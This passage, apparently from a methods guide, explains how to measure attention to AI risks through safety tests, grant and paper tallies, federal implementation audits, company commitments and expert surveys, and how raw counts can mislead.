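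A better approach is to give each risk one of four codes: a public test, a private test with published results, a claim of testing without results, or no test found. Suppose a developer's portfolio should cover ten risks. Four have public tests, three have private tests with published results, one has only a claim of testing, and two have no test that the analyst could find. An analyst who counted only public tests would report six gaps, at least three of which would be false. It would be more accurate to report that the developer has published evidence of testing for seven risks, may test for an eighth, and has no known test for the other two.

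For each private test, the analyst should ask:

- which ability or behavior the test measures, and with how many tasks
- which version of the model the testers used, and when
- whether they switched off safeguards and tried to draw out the model's full abilities
- what they found
- who ran the test, and whether that person or group can confirm the answers

The last question matters because developers have reasons to be selective. One of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that developers often run evaluations only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. A refusal to answer should get its own note, since it could hide a bad result or a missing test, or reflect an ordinary confidentiality agreement.

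If the stakes are high enough, a regulator or independent reviewer can read a random sample of the private tests under a confidentiality agreement and check whether they measure what the developer claims. The reviewer can then publish how many tests passed this check without revealing any questions. This would catch problems like MMLU's "misalignment" questions, whose label suggests they test a model's goals, though most come from a philosophy exam.

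## Tracing grants and research to the risks they address

Funders and researchers often start work on a risk before anyone has written a law or built a test for it, so grants and papers can show attention that doesn't appear in other records. The analyst labels each grant or paper with the risk it addresses, then adds up the funding and the number of grants and papers for each risk. Grants and papers are harder to label than laws because many grant records are one line long, and researchers often name their method but not the danger they want to reduce.

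### From records to totals

The analyst first chooses a period and collects every award the funders made in it. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a grant list from the field's largest funder (now called Coefficient Giving), gives each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. One entry is $1,557,000 for "Operating Expenses" at Timaeus, a research group. To tag this grant, the analyst has to look up what Timaeus works on. If it works on several risks, "general support" is a better label than a guess about which one the grant funds.

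A funder's own categories are an unreliable filter for finding relevant grants. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from around the world. The foundation filed the 2025 grant of $300,000 under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant of $150,000 under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance." Searching the grants' stated purposes would find both.

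The analyst also has to avoid counting the same money twice. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an overview of funders by an online grantmaking platform, reports that Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now also makes grants. If BlueDot grants some of that money to others, the analyst should count it only once.

Some grants address several risks. Assigning the whole grant to its main risk hides the others, and counting it in full under each makes the totals exceed the money spent. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) handles this well by giving a range for each area. It assigns each of 89 organizations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supported to one or two cause areas. The minimum for an area counts only organizations that clearly work mainly on it, and the maximum adds the full amount for every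 organization that might. For AI, the range is $28.2 million to $30.6 million, out of $34.2 million in total. For catastrophic risks other than AI and biology, it is $30,000 to $292,000, so the choice of rule changes this figure almost tenfold while hardly affecting the one for AI.

### Ten grants, two rankings

These ten invented grants address three risks. The last one addresses two of them.

| Grant | Risk | Amount |
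|---|---|---|
| New research institute | Misalignment | $4,000,000 |
| Defenses for AI agents | System security | $700,000 |
| Protection of model weights | System security | $500,000 |
| Security fellowships | System security | $300,000 |
| Simulated markets of trading agents | Multi-agent | $100,000 |
| Doctoral stipend | Multi-agent | $80,000 |
| Benchmark for collusion | Multi-agent | $60,000 |
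| Workshop | Multi-agent | $40,000 |
| Legal study of colluding agents | Multi-agent | $20,000 |
| Secure communication between agents | Security and multi-agent | $400,000 |

Splitting the last grant equally gives these totals:

| Risk | Money | Share of money | Awards | Share of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | $4.0 million | 65% | 1 | 10% |
| System security | $1.7 million | 27% | 3.5 | 35% |
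| Multi-agent | $0.5 million | 8% | 5.5 | 55% |

The ranking by money is the reverse of the ranking by number of awards. Assigning the last grant entirely to security or entirely to multi-agent risks wouldn't change either ranking.

The amount of money awarded is the better guide to how much work the funders are paying for, but a single grant can determine the result. Misalignment, for example, would have no funding without the institute. Costs also vary by field, since experiments on large models need expensive computing and legal research doesn't. Counting awards gives a better idea of how many separate projects exist, but it gives the $20,000 legal study the same weight as the institute. The analyst should report both measures and say how much of each total comes from the largest grant.

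Grant sizes differ just as sharply among real funders. According to Manifund, BlueDot had made about 1,250 grants in 2026 by November 1, worth about $9 million in total. The two Coefficient Giving funds that Manifund tracks listed 88 grants for 2026, worth $287 million in total. If an analyst pooled these records and counted grants, the result would mostly reflect what BlueDot's applicants wanted to work on.

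### What published funding figures leave out

Coefficient Giving's public database omits some of its largest grants. Manifund names three: $160 million to an organization called Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. These total almost as much as all the grants the two funds listed for 2026, so a ranking based on the database could be wrong even if every grant were tagged correctly. The database's totals for past years also change. In the two weeks before October 1, 2026, one fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient Giving re-dated or reclassified some grants.

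Manifund's overview reports totals by funder, and the SFF analysis puts all AI work in one category. Neither shows how much money goes to any one risk, so an analyst who needs that figure has to tag individual grants by risk.

Counting only work labeled "AI safety" also leaves out money for some risks in the catalog. Granted AI's *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026), a report by a company that sells grant-finding software, describes Humanity AI, a $500 million fund that ten foundations announced in October 2025. The fund is meant to support work on democracy, education and the protection of creative work from automation over five years. If the foundations spend the money evenly, that is $100 million a year, more than any funder in Manifund's overview gave in 2025 except Coefficient Giving. Manifund doesn't list Humanity AI, so an analyst who relied on its overview could wrongly report that socioeconomic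 risks get almost no philanthropic money. Much of the money for those risks comes from foundations that don't call their work AI safety.

### What researchers publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six U.S. universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They credited a university with half a paper if half of the paper's authors worked there.

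Strauss and colleagues' main finding is that only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers deal with high-risk uses and effects of AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. But these are percentages of all generative AI papers, most of which aren't about safety. They found the high-risk papers with a separate keyword search, so those aren't all about safety either. For example, a paper on a better model for financial forecasting would count under finance. The last column below estimates how many papers in each area are about safety, based on the percentages they report.

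| Area | Papers | Share about safety | Safety papers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 62 | 26% | 16 |
| Misinformation | 61 | 38% | 23 |
| Accuracy | 52 | 55% | 29 |
| Finance | 45 | 18% | 8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 22 | 85% | 19 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 22 | 38% | 8 |
| Advertising and hiring | 21 | 28% | 6 |
| Copyright | 5 | 94% | 5 |

Medicine drops from first to fourth. These areas account for roughly 16% of all safety papers, which is less alarming than 4% or 6%. The low counts for persuasion and copyright still suggest gaps, although the keywords probably missed some papers. For medicine, the listed keywords are "hospital," "clinician" and "health insurance," so the search could easily miss a paper about chatbots that advise patients.

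Strauss and colleagues also assigned each safety paper to just one of eight categories. They put several papers on sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter and agree with users, under "alignment." This made research on the effects of released products look scarcer than it was, so they counted behavioral papers separately.

As with grants, the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies (3,578 to 1,527), but the companies' papers had about 120,000 citations and the universities' about 79,000. A single paper can greatly affect citation totals. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, while the OpenAI papers they include have fewer than 18,000 combined.

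*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers more papers but defines safety more narrowly. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, and it labeled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Only 45 of the safety papers are about multi-agent safety, 3 about biological risks and 2 about AI welfare.

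The count for biological risks probably understates the research on them, because biosecurity researchers have little reason to publish at machine learning conferences and another 55 papers are about testing for dangerous capabilities, which can include biological ones. Unfair discrimination isn't among the post's 17 safety categories because the classifier treated fairness as a separate field. The largest safety categories are mostly types of research rather than risks, such as interpretability (657 papers), which studies how models work internally, so matching them to a catalog of risks would require reading the papers.

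Neither audit shows which topics deserve more work. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate areas of technical research from 1 to 5 on whether solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. They ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings. Research on multi-agent interactions ranked consistently high, which makes its 2% share of conference safety papers look more like a real gap.

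The survey by O'Brien and colleagues is weak evidence. The top-ranked area, on how abilities emerge as models grow, scored 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25, but only three people rated its importance. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, the area would have dropped to third. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had published on the listed areas and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew, so many probably rated their own field. They also left out areas with two or fewer ratings, so an area could miss the ranking because few people study it. The survey excluded policy and social research.

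### Comparing funders' priorities with the catalog

Calls for proposals describe what a funder wants to support. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), funds only work on risks from misaligned AI (UK AISI, *Our priority research areas*). Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance covered six kinds of work, including law and company policy, but only where relevant to catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving also asked for proposals on engineered biological threats (*Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*) and on health and wellbeing as AI advances (Arizona State University, *Funding Opportunity*, 2026). Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and other funders issued a joint call on multi-agent safety.

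| Call | Closest MIT subdomains |
|---|---|
| Alignment Project | AI pursuing its own goals |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; weapons and mass harm; governance failure |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Weapons and mass harm |
| Coefficient Giving, health and wellbeing | No close match |
| Schmidt Sciences and partners | Multi-agent risks |

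These matches are rough because most calls aren't organized by risk. The Alignment Project sorts its questions by academic discipline, and Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists cryptography, complexity theory and economics among the disciplines. UK AISI warns that it describes some fields in more detail only because its staff and collaborators have worked on them more, so readers can't infer its priorities from the number of questions in each field.

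Still, the priorities differ from those in U.S. federal documents, which rarely mention multi-agent risks or AI pursuing its own goals. Each of these risks has its own call. None of the five calls is about environmental harm, AI welfare or the concentration of power. However, Manifund reports that Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, supports work on AI welfare and finds most of its grants without a call, and that the Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund lists power concentration among its interests.

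### Work that the records miss

Grant records omit what AI developers spend on their own safety teams, but show some of what they give to others. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million to which developers contributed. Papers reveal part of the internal work, but companies choose what to publish. Strauss and colleagues found a steep drop in Google DeepMind's papers between 2023 and 2024 and cite reporting that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons. If companies publish fewer papers on a risk, they may therefore be withholding research rather than doing less of it.

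Classified research is missing too, which matters most for weapons and cyberattacks. An analyst who finds no grants on AI and nuclear weapons should record "unknown," since governments would probably keep much of the research on this topic secret.

General research can help with a risk without naming it. One Alignment Project grant went to Stanford researchers who are testing a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. They hope to make the results of training more predictable. Because the fund supports only alignment, an analyst can tag the grant correctly. If a physics or computer science program had paid for the same work, the grant record might not mention safety.

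Much safety research may have general funding of this kind. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found a link to a known safety organization or funder in 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that it could check. The search probably missed about 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain the other 804 papers.

### Whether a call for proposals shows attention

A call for proposals shows that a funder's staff have noticed a problem and want to pay for work on it, but not that anyone has received money. In its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving planned to award $8 million to $10 million in grants. Nineteen days after applications closed in February 2026, it announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned.

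The multi-agent call offered up to $10 million and closed in August 2026. According to Manifund, Schmidt Sciences had not announced any recipients as of November 1. The funders had promised decisions in the autumn, so they still had time, but it would be premature to count the $10 million as spending on multi-agent risks.

Funders can also give more than they planned. SFF expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. A funder may also close a funding call while remaining interested in the area. When Coefficient Giving closed its AI governance call, it said it expected to increase its giving in the area but wanted staff to spend more time looking for gaps themselves.

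Even when awards are announced, the amount granted can be unclear. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the Alignment Project funded 60 projects and had £27 million in total funding available. The project's website says that UK AISI and its partners awarded over £27 million in the first round alone. The average grant was about £450,000 if the website is right, but less if some of the money was for later rounds. Adding up the individual awards would show which is correct.

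The analyst should therefore record planned, awarded and paid amounts in separate columns. For now, the multi-agent call belongs only in the first.

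## Why a mention is weak evidence that a risk is covered

A law that mentions a risk reduces it only if the law requires some action and a particular body is responsible for that action and has the money and staff to carry it out. That body then has to act, and the action has to work. A count of documents that mention the risk mostly shows the beginning of this process.

| Step | Evidence that would show it | What a document count can tell |
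|---|---|---|
| Mention | The passage itself | How many documents have such a passage |
| Stated duty | An action that somebody "shall" or "must" take | Something, if coders record duties separately |
| Named owner | The responsible body's name, in the text or an official list | Something, if coders record names |
| Budget | Appropriations, staff numbers | Almost nothing |
| Implementation | Published rules, reports, inspections or fines | Nothing |
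| Effect | Less harm than there would have been without the action | Nothing |

Depth scores are only slightly stronger evidence than mentions, since a bill can be rated as good coverage on the day of its introduction in Congress. Many bills never become law, and Hung and colleagues found that some enacted documents in their corpus took up to 664 days to do so. They also describe a document that calls for a roadmap on security vulnerabilities but sets no criteria for judging the roadmap.

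### One requirement, step by step

Executive Order 13859, from February 2019, directed federal agencies with the power to regulate AI to publish plans for doing so. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined how agencies responded in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*.

Each plan had to list the agency's legal powers over AI, the information it collected from companies and any rules it was considering. The White House budget office supplied a template and set a May 2021 deadline, although its guidance came out about 16 months late.

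It was much less clear which agencies had to comply. The order applied to "implementing agencies" with regulatory authority and left a government committee to decide which ones qualified. Lawrence and colleagues found no public list and got no answer from a committee member they asked, so they drew up their own list of 41 agencies.

By November 2022, 5 of the 41 had posted a plan. The compliance rate could be higher, since the order may not have applied to all 41. But the Department of Transportation, whose agencies set safety rules for aircraft and cars, had posted nothing. Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of staff, expertise and leadership, and say vague instructions made the problem worse. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2% of new machine learning PhDs took government jobs in 2020, while 60% went into industry. They don't rule out other explanations, such as agencies expecting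 a president's policy not to last.

The published plans also varied in substance. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI directly or indirectly, and four regulatory actions it planned to take. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. A tally of published plans counts the two equally. Even the health department's plan is not evidence that AI in hospitals became safer. If we counted documents instead, the executive order would get the same score whether all 41 agencies had complied or none had.

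### How many federal requirements agencies carried out

Lawrence and colleagues checked 45 requirements from two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020, and the plans were one of them. They searched public sources in late 2022, counted requirements as implemented even if the action came late, and resolved ambiguous cases in the agencies' favor.

| Source of the requirements | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented | Total |
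|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 (AI leadership) | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 |
| Executive Order 13960 (trustworthy AI) | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 26 | 7 | 45 |

These counts come from the paper's appendix, the best source because the paper's other figures are inconsistent. The main text reports 11 implemented requirements but gives the percentage for 12, which is 27%. The abstract says "fewer than 40 percent." The summary table seems to have two column headings reversed, which would make it look as if agencies had implemented only 16%.

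The 27% is a minimum. If agencies had carried out all 26 requirements whose status is unknown, the rate would be 84%. The study therefore shows that outsiders couldn't confirm that agencies met most of their duties, not that agencies ignored them. The seven requirements that agencies appear to have missed are stronger evidence. One was a memorandum, due in October 2021, on how agencies should buy AI and reduce discriminatory effects. A coder could reasonably mark the AI in Government Act as covering discrimination, yet a year after the deadline the memorandum didn't exist. Many of the other requirements were about promoting AI, so the overall rate is only a rough guide to how agencies handle duties to reduce risks.

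Executive Order 13960 also required agencies to publish inventories of the AI they use. Lawrence and colleagues found none for 168 of 220 agencies, but some of those may not have used AI. Among 49 agencies that an earlier report had found using it, 23 (47%) had no inventory. Published inventories had omissions too. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory left out the facial recognition system that Customs and Border Protection uses on travelers, even though the agency had a public website about it.

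A later official review by GAO was more favorable. It examined 13 requirements on AI management and hiring from Executive Order 14110 and found that agencies had fully implemented all those due by March 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *GAO*, a third-party summary. The results probably differ partly because GAO can ask agencies for records, while Lawrence and colleagues had only public sources. The tasks, such as setting up councils and issuing guidance, were also relatively easy. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists argued in Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024) that years of underfunding at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were affecting its work on the same order. That is one expert's opinion, but it is consistent with GAO's finding because technical work costs more than setting up a council.

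Carrying out a requirement doesn't guarantee an effect, either. Agencies submitted every infrastructure risk assessment that the same order required, but nearly all of the assessments left out how likely the risks were.

Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) has since reviewed whether agencies appointed chief AI officers and published compliance plans. According to FedScoop, it recommended making the officers' role more visible, which suggests that even a named owner can be hard for outsiders to hold to account. GAO had counted 94 government-wide AI requirements by July 2025. An analyst could use that list to repeat the 2022 study and pick out the requirements that concern a risk in the catalog.

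### What companies did about their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

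A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have kept its promise and still scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and the White House set up no system to check whether companies complied. The scoring also took judgment, and two researchers who scored everything independently agreed 75.6% of the time. About half of the final scores were "yes," so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. That puts kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, at roughly 0.5, so small differences between companies' scores mean little.

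Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies got zero. The paper reports an average of 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The higher figure is impossible because only five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 10 ÷ 48, or 20.8%. Some of the 11 may protect their weights well and keep the details private for security reasons. Others largely don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

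High scores can be misleading too. The average score for labeling AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, but half of the companies don't make models that produce either, and many got full credit because they had nothing to label.

The indicators for sharing information show how much the choice of step matters:

| Indicator | Companies meeting it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
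| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |

All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, so an analyst who checked only for membership in a forum would report full compliance. But Wang and colleagues couldn't establish that the consortium's members shared information about risks there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

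Even good evidence of compliance wouldn't prove that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fit the commitments better. If so, those companies would have done some of what looks like compliance anyway.

### When the text is silent but a law applies

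Document counts can also make a risk look less covered than it is. When Hung and colleagues combined breadth and depth, finance and health care had the largest gaps between experts' ratings of vulnerability and federal coverage. AGORA excludes most general law, which probably explains part of these gaps. The health department's 11 statutes suggest how much an AI archive could miss for a single agency.

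For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from rejecting applicants because of their race, whether a bank clerk or an AI system makes the decision. The act predates modern AI and never mentions it, so it adds nothing to the count for discrimination in finance.

But a general law has to pass through the same steps as an AI law, and it may miss problems specific to AI. Hung and colleagues say that general rules for finance and health care may not fully address algorithmic manipulation and the difficulty of explaining AI decisions.

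Before reporting a gap, the analyst should therefore use a separate column to record general laws that address the harm. Some of these laws will cover a risk only partly. Competition law, for instance, covers some multi-agent risks because it prohibits companies from agreeing on prices, but it's less clear whether it applies when their pricing systems learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

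### How frameworks became companies

A count can also change meaning when someone else reports it. In 2024, FM magazine opened its article on the MIT catalog by reporting that companies on average overlook nearly two-thirds of the risk subdomains. The actual result, given further down in the article, is that the average AI risk framework mentioned 34% of the subdomains and left out the other 66%.

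The frameworks were 43 published papers and reports, and the MIT team had not examined how any company manages its risks. A company can use several frameworks or none. Companies may well overlook many risks, but this study provides no evidence either way. The word "overlooking" also implies a mistake, but a paper about language models may leave out autonomous weapons because they are outside its subject.

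The federal audit would be easy to misreport in the same way. Of its 684 documents, 38 mention environmental harm, but the documents include failed bills and leave out general pollution law. A headline saying that the U.S. government ignores environmental harm in 94% of its AI rules would therefore be wrong. Analysts can make such mistakes less likely by saying what they counted in the main sentence, so that a reporter who copies only that sentence still gets it right. For example, they could write, "Of 684 federal documents about AI, including bills that never passed, 38 mention environmental harm."

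### When a count of laws predicts the outcome

Counting mentions is still useful because it is quick, easy to repeat, and can reveal some gaps. If no AI document mentions a risk, those documents can't have given anyone a specific duty to reduce it. But a high count doesn't show that a risk is covered, because the process can still fail at any step after the mention.

In climate policy, the number of laws even predicts the result that the laws are meant to achieve. Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by national climate legislation*, compared 1,092 laws and executive orders with emissions in 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. In simplified form, their model is:

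ln(CO2 emissions ÷ GDP) = −0.0078 × recent laws − 0.0179 × older laws + other factors

Each climate law passed in the previous three years is associated with emissions about 0.78% lower relative to GDP, and each older law with emissions about 1.79% lower. For a country with two recent laws and four older ones, the model implies emissions about 8% lower than with no climate laws. By 2016, the estimated worldwide reduction was 5.9 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, more than the United States emitted.

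Several things made this test possible:

- **A common outcome.** Researchers have yearly emissions figures for each country in the same unit, and the figures don't depend on whether a country has passed a climate law.
- **Many laws at different times.** The world had 145 climate laws at the end of 1999 and was adding more than 120 a year by 2009–2013, so the researchers could compare countries before and after they acted.
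- **A broad list of laws.** The database includes energy, transport and forestry laws that affect emissions, even if their main purpose is something else. AGORA is much narrower.
- **Data on other causes.** The model accounts for national income, the business cycle, temperature and the strength of the rule of law. It also removes fixed differences between countries and trends that all countries share.

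The results are still correlations. A country where voters become more worried about the climate might pass more laws and also burn less coal for other reasons, and the laws' estimated effect would include that reduction too. The difference between gases does support a real effect. Most of the laws are about energy, and the link is much stronger for CO2, which comes largely from energy use, than for other greenhouse gases.

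Acts of parliament accounted for most of the estimated reduction. Eskander and Fankhauser found no significant effect of executive orders, many of which they describe as mainly aspirational. This is a reason to count acts and executive orders separately in AI audits, but not to assume that acts work better. In the 2022 study of federal agencies, Lawrence and colleagues could confirm the implementation of 7 of the 22 requirements with deadlines in the two executive orders, and none of the four in the AI in Government Act.

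Eskander and Fankhauser also tried weighting each law by the strength of the rule of law in the country that passed it. The long-term reduction per law then ranges from 0.27% where the rule of law is weakest to 2.43% where it is strongest. This ninefold difference follows from the model's assumption that a law's effect is proportional to the rule-of-law score, though it's plausible that enforcement matters this much. The weighted version explains the data about as well as the simple count does.

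### Could incident data support the same test for AI?

For AI as a whole, a statistical test probably can't yet show whether laws reduce harm. The obvious measure is the number of reported incidents, but that depends on both how many harms occur and how many are reported, and a good law can change both. Suppose a state has 100 AI harms a year, of which 10 become public. A new law reduces the harms to 80 and requires companies to report them, and 40 become public. Reported incidents have quadrupled while actual harm has fallen by a fifth, so the test would make the law look harmful. Emissions data don't have this problem, because passing a climate law doesn't make a country's existing emissions easier to see.

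Researchers would also need to know how much people use AI in each place, just as Eskander and Fankhauser divided emissions by GDP. If incidents rise by 50% while AI use doubles, the rate of incidents has fallen by a quarter. Most AI laws have also been in effect for much less time than the 18 years in the climate study. For rare disasters, such as a biological attack planned with AI, the count would most likely be zero in any given year with or without a useful law.

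A narrower test could work for a harm that somebody already measures for other reasons. For example, U.S. mortgage lenders must report applicants' race and whether they approved the loan. If some states passed laws on AI in lending and others didn't, researchers could compare how the difference in rejection rates between racial groups changed in the two sets of states. They would have records from before the laws, and the reporting rules would stay the same. The hard part would be finding out which lenders used AI in their decisions, since the laws couldn't have much effect on lenders that didn't use it.

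## Telling neglect from a justified low priority

Governments and companies can't act on every risk at once, so some rows in a coverage table should have low counts. A low count is evidence of neglect only if the analyst compares it with a measure of need.

Severity and likelihood aren't enough to measure need, because they leave out how much further action would help. Suppose two risks each appear in 10 documents. Risk A has a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and risk B has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected losses are $10 billion and $100 million, so A looks 100 times as important. But if the best available rule for A would prevent 1% of its expected loss, and the best one for B would prevent half, the rules would save $100 million and $50 million. If they cost $80 million and $10 million to carry out, the net benefit is $20 million for A's rule and $40 million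 for B's.

### Innocent explanations and how to test them

Before reporting neglect, the analyst should check whether the institution had a good reason to give the risk little attention.

| Possible reason | Test | Result that points to neglect |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is minor or unlikely | Get estimates of severity and likelihood from outside the corpus | The estimates match those for risks with far more coverage |
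| Nobody has a workable measure yet | Search mitigation catalogs and other industries | A promising measure exists, but nobody has tried it |
| It is too early to act | Compare the time a response takes with the time until the harm | The response would arrive too late |
| Another body is better placed | Name the body and find its duty, staff and record | No body accepts the job |
| Existing law is sufficient | Apply the law to a concrete case | The regulator can't act, or the victim has no remedy |

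If nobody knows how to reduce a risk, legislators have good grounds for not writing a rule, but research funders have a reason to pay for work on it. The risk's absence from a table of grants would therefore be worrying, even though its absence from a table of laws would be reasonable.

Waiting can be reasonable too, because early rules may target the wrong technology. But some bills in the federal corpus took almost two years to become law. If an agency then needed a year to write detailed rules, the process would take almost three years, so legislators who waited until a harm was two years away would be too late. AI products change much faster. Hung and colleagues point out that less than 100 days passed between the launches of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

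### An expert survey as a measure of need

The expert ratings in the federal audit come from a separate study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk.

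For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once for "business as usual," with no additional AI safeguards, and once with "pragmatic," cost-effective safeguards. They also rated how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors is to each risk and judged who is responsible for addressing it.

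The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity on the five-level scale, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
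| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with safeguards.

These ratings make the low federal count for power centralization harder to justify. Experts gave power centralization about the same chance of catastrophe as competitive dynamics, but 12 times as many federal documents mention competitive dynamics. Some of those documents may only encourage the AI race. If the ratings are roughly right, low severity can't explain the difference. A lack of workable measures against power centralization might explain part of it, because experts expected pragmatic safeguards to cut the chance of catastrophe by almost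 60% for competitive dynamics but only about 40% for power centralization. However, Saeri and colleagues didn't ask directly how well any measure would work, and each expert had to imagine what the "pragmatic" safeguards would be.

The survey can't show neglect by itself, since it didn't examine what governments or companies are doing. A TechTarget article uses it to discuss whether AI governance covers the full range of risks, and argues that policymakers respond faster to security threats than to concerns such as transparency and the concentration of power. The federal document counts fit that argument for the concentration of power but not for transparency, since more documents mention transparency than cyberattacks and weapons.

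### How far to trust the ratings

Even with pragmatic safeguards, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Taken literally, no risk is minor enough to justify a low count, so the survey does little to show which low counts are justified.

Readers have good reasons not to take the probabilities literally. If the 18 risks at or above 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues caution against such a calculation because they didn't ask about the combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. A single large cyberattack, for instance, could count under several risks. They also describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude," which is compatible with a true probability of 1% where the experts estimated 10%.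 In earlier forecasting studies they cite, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did.

The order of the risks is somewhat more useful than the probabilities, but a different group judged each risk because experts rated only risks in fields where they claimed expertise. The groups ranged from 34 experts for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who specialize in a risk may be unusually worried about it, and that worry may be stronger in some fields than in others.

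One question avoided this problem by asking all the experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralization, with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. An analyst could therefore cite the severity ranking to excuse a low count for overreliance, or cite the experts' top concerns to report it as a gap.

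The severity scale also treats very different harms as equal. One expert on discrimination thought that pragmatic safeguards would struggle to keep the cost of discrimination under $20 billion a year. Over five years that is $100 billion, which puts many small losses from biased hiring and lending on the same level as a million deaths. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm a system does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it, and gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function. The formula works less well for some groups of patients, who may miss out on transplants as a result, but the alternative could be a costly blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. For a gap analysis, the additional harm is usually the better measure, since governing AI can't prevent harm that would happen anyway.

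The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the survey and reviewed its design, which matters because finance came out as one of the most vulnerable sectors. Saeri and colleagues report that the bank had no influence on data collection, analysis or reporting.

### The tests applied to environmental harm

Federal AI documents seldom mention environmental harm and almost never discuss it in depth. Experts in the survey gave this harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic even with pragmatic safeguards, so the survey doesn't support dismissing it as minor. But the estimate comes from only 34 people, and it's unclear what they had in mind, because "catastrophic" could mean ecological devastation across a continent or a financial loss of $100 billion.

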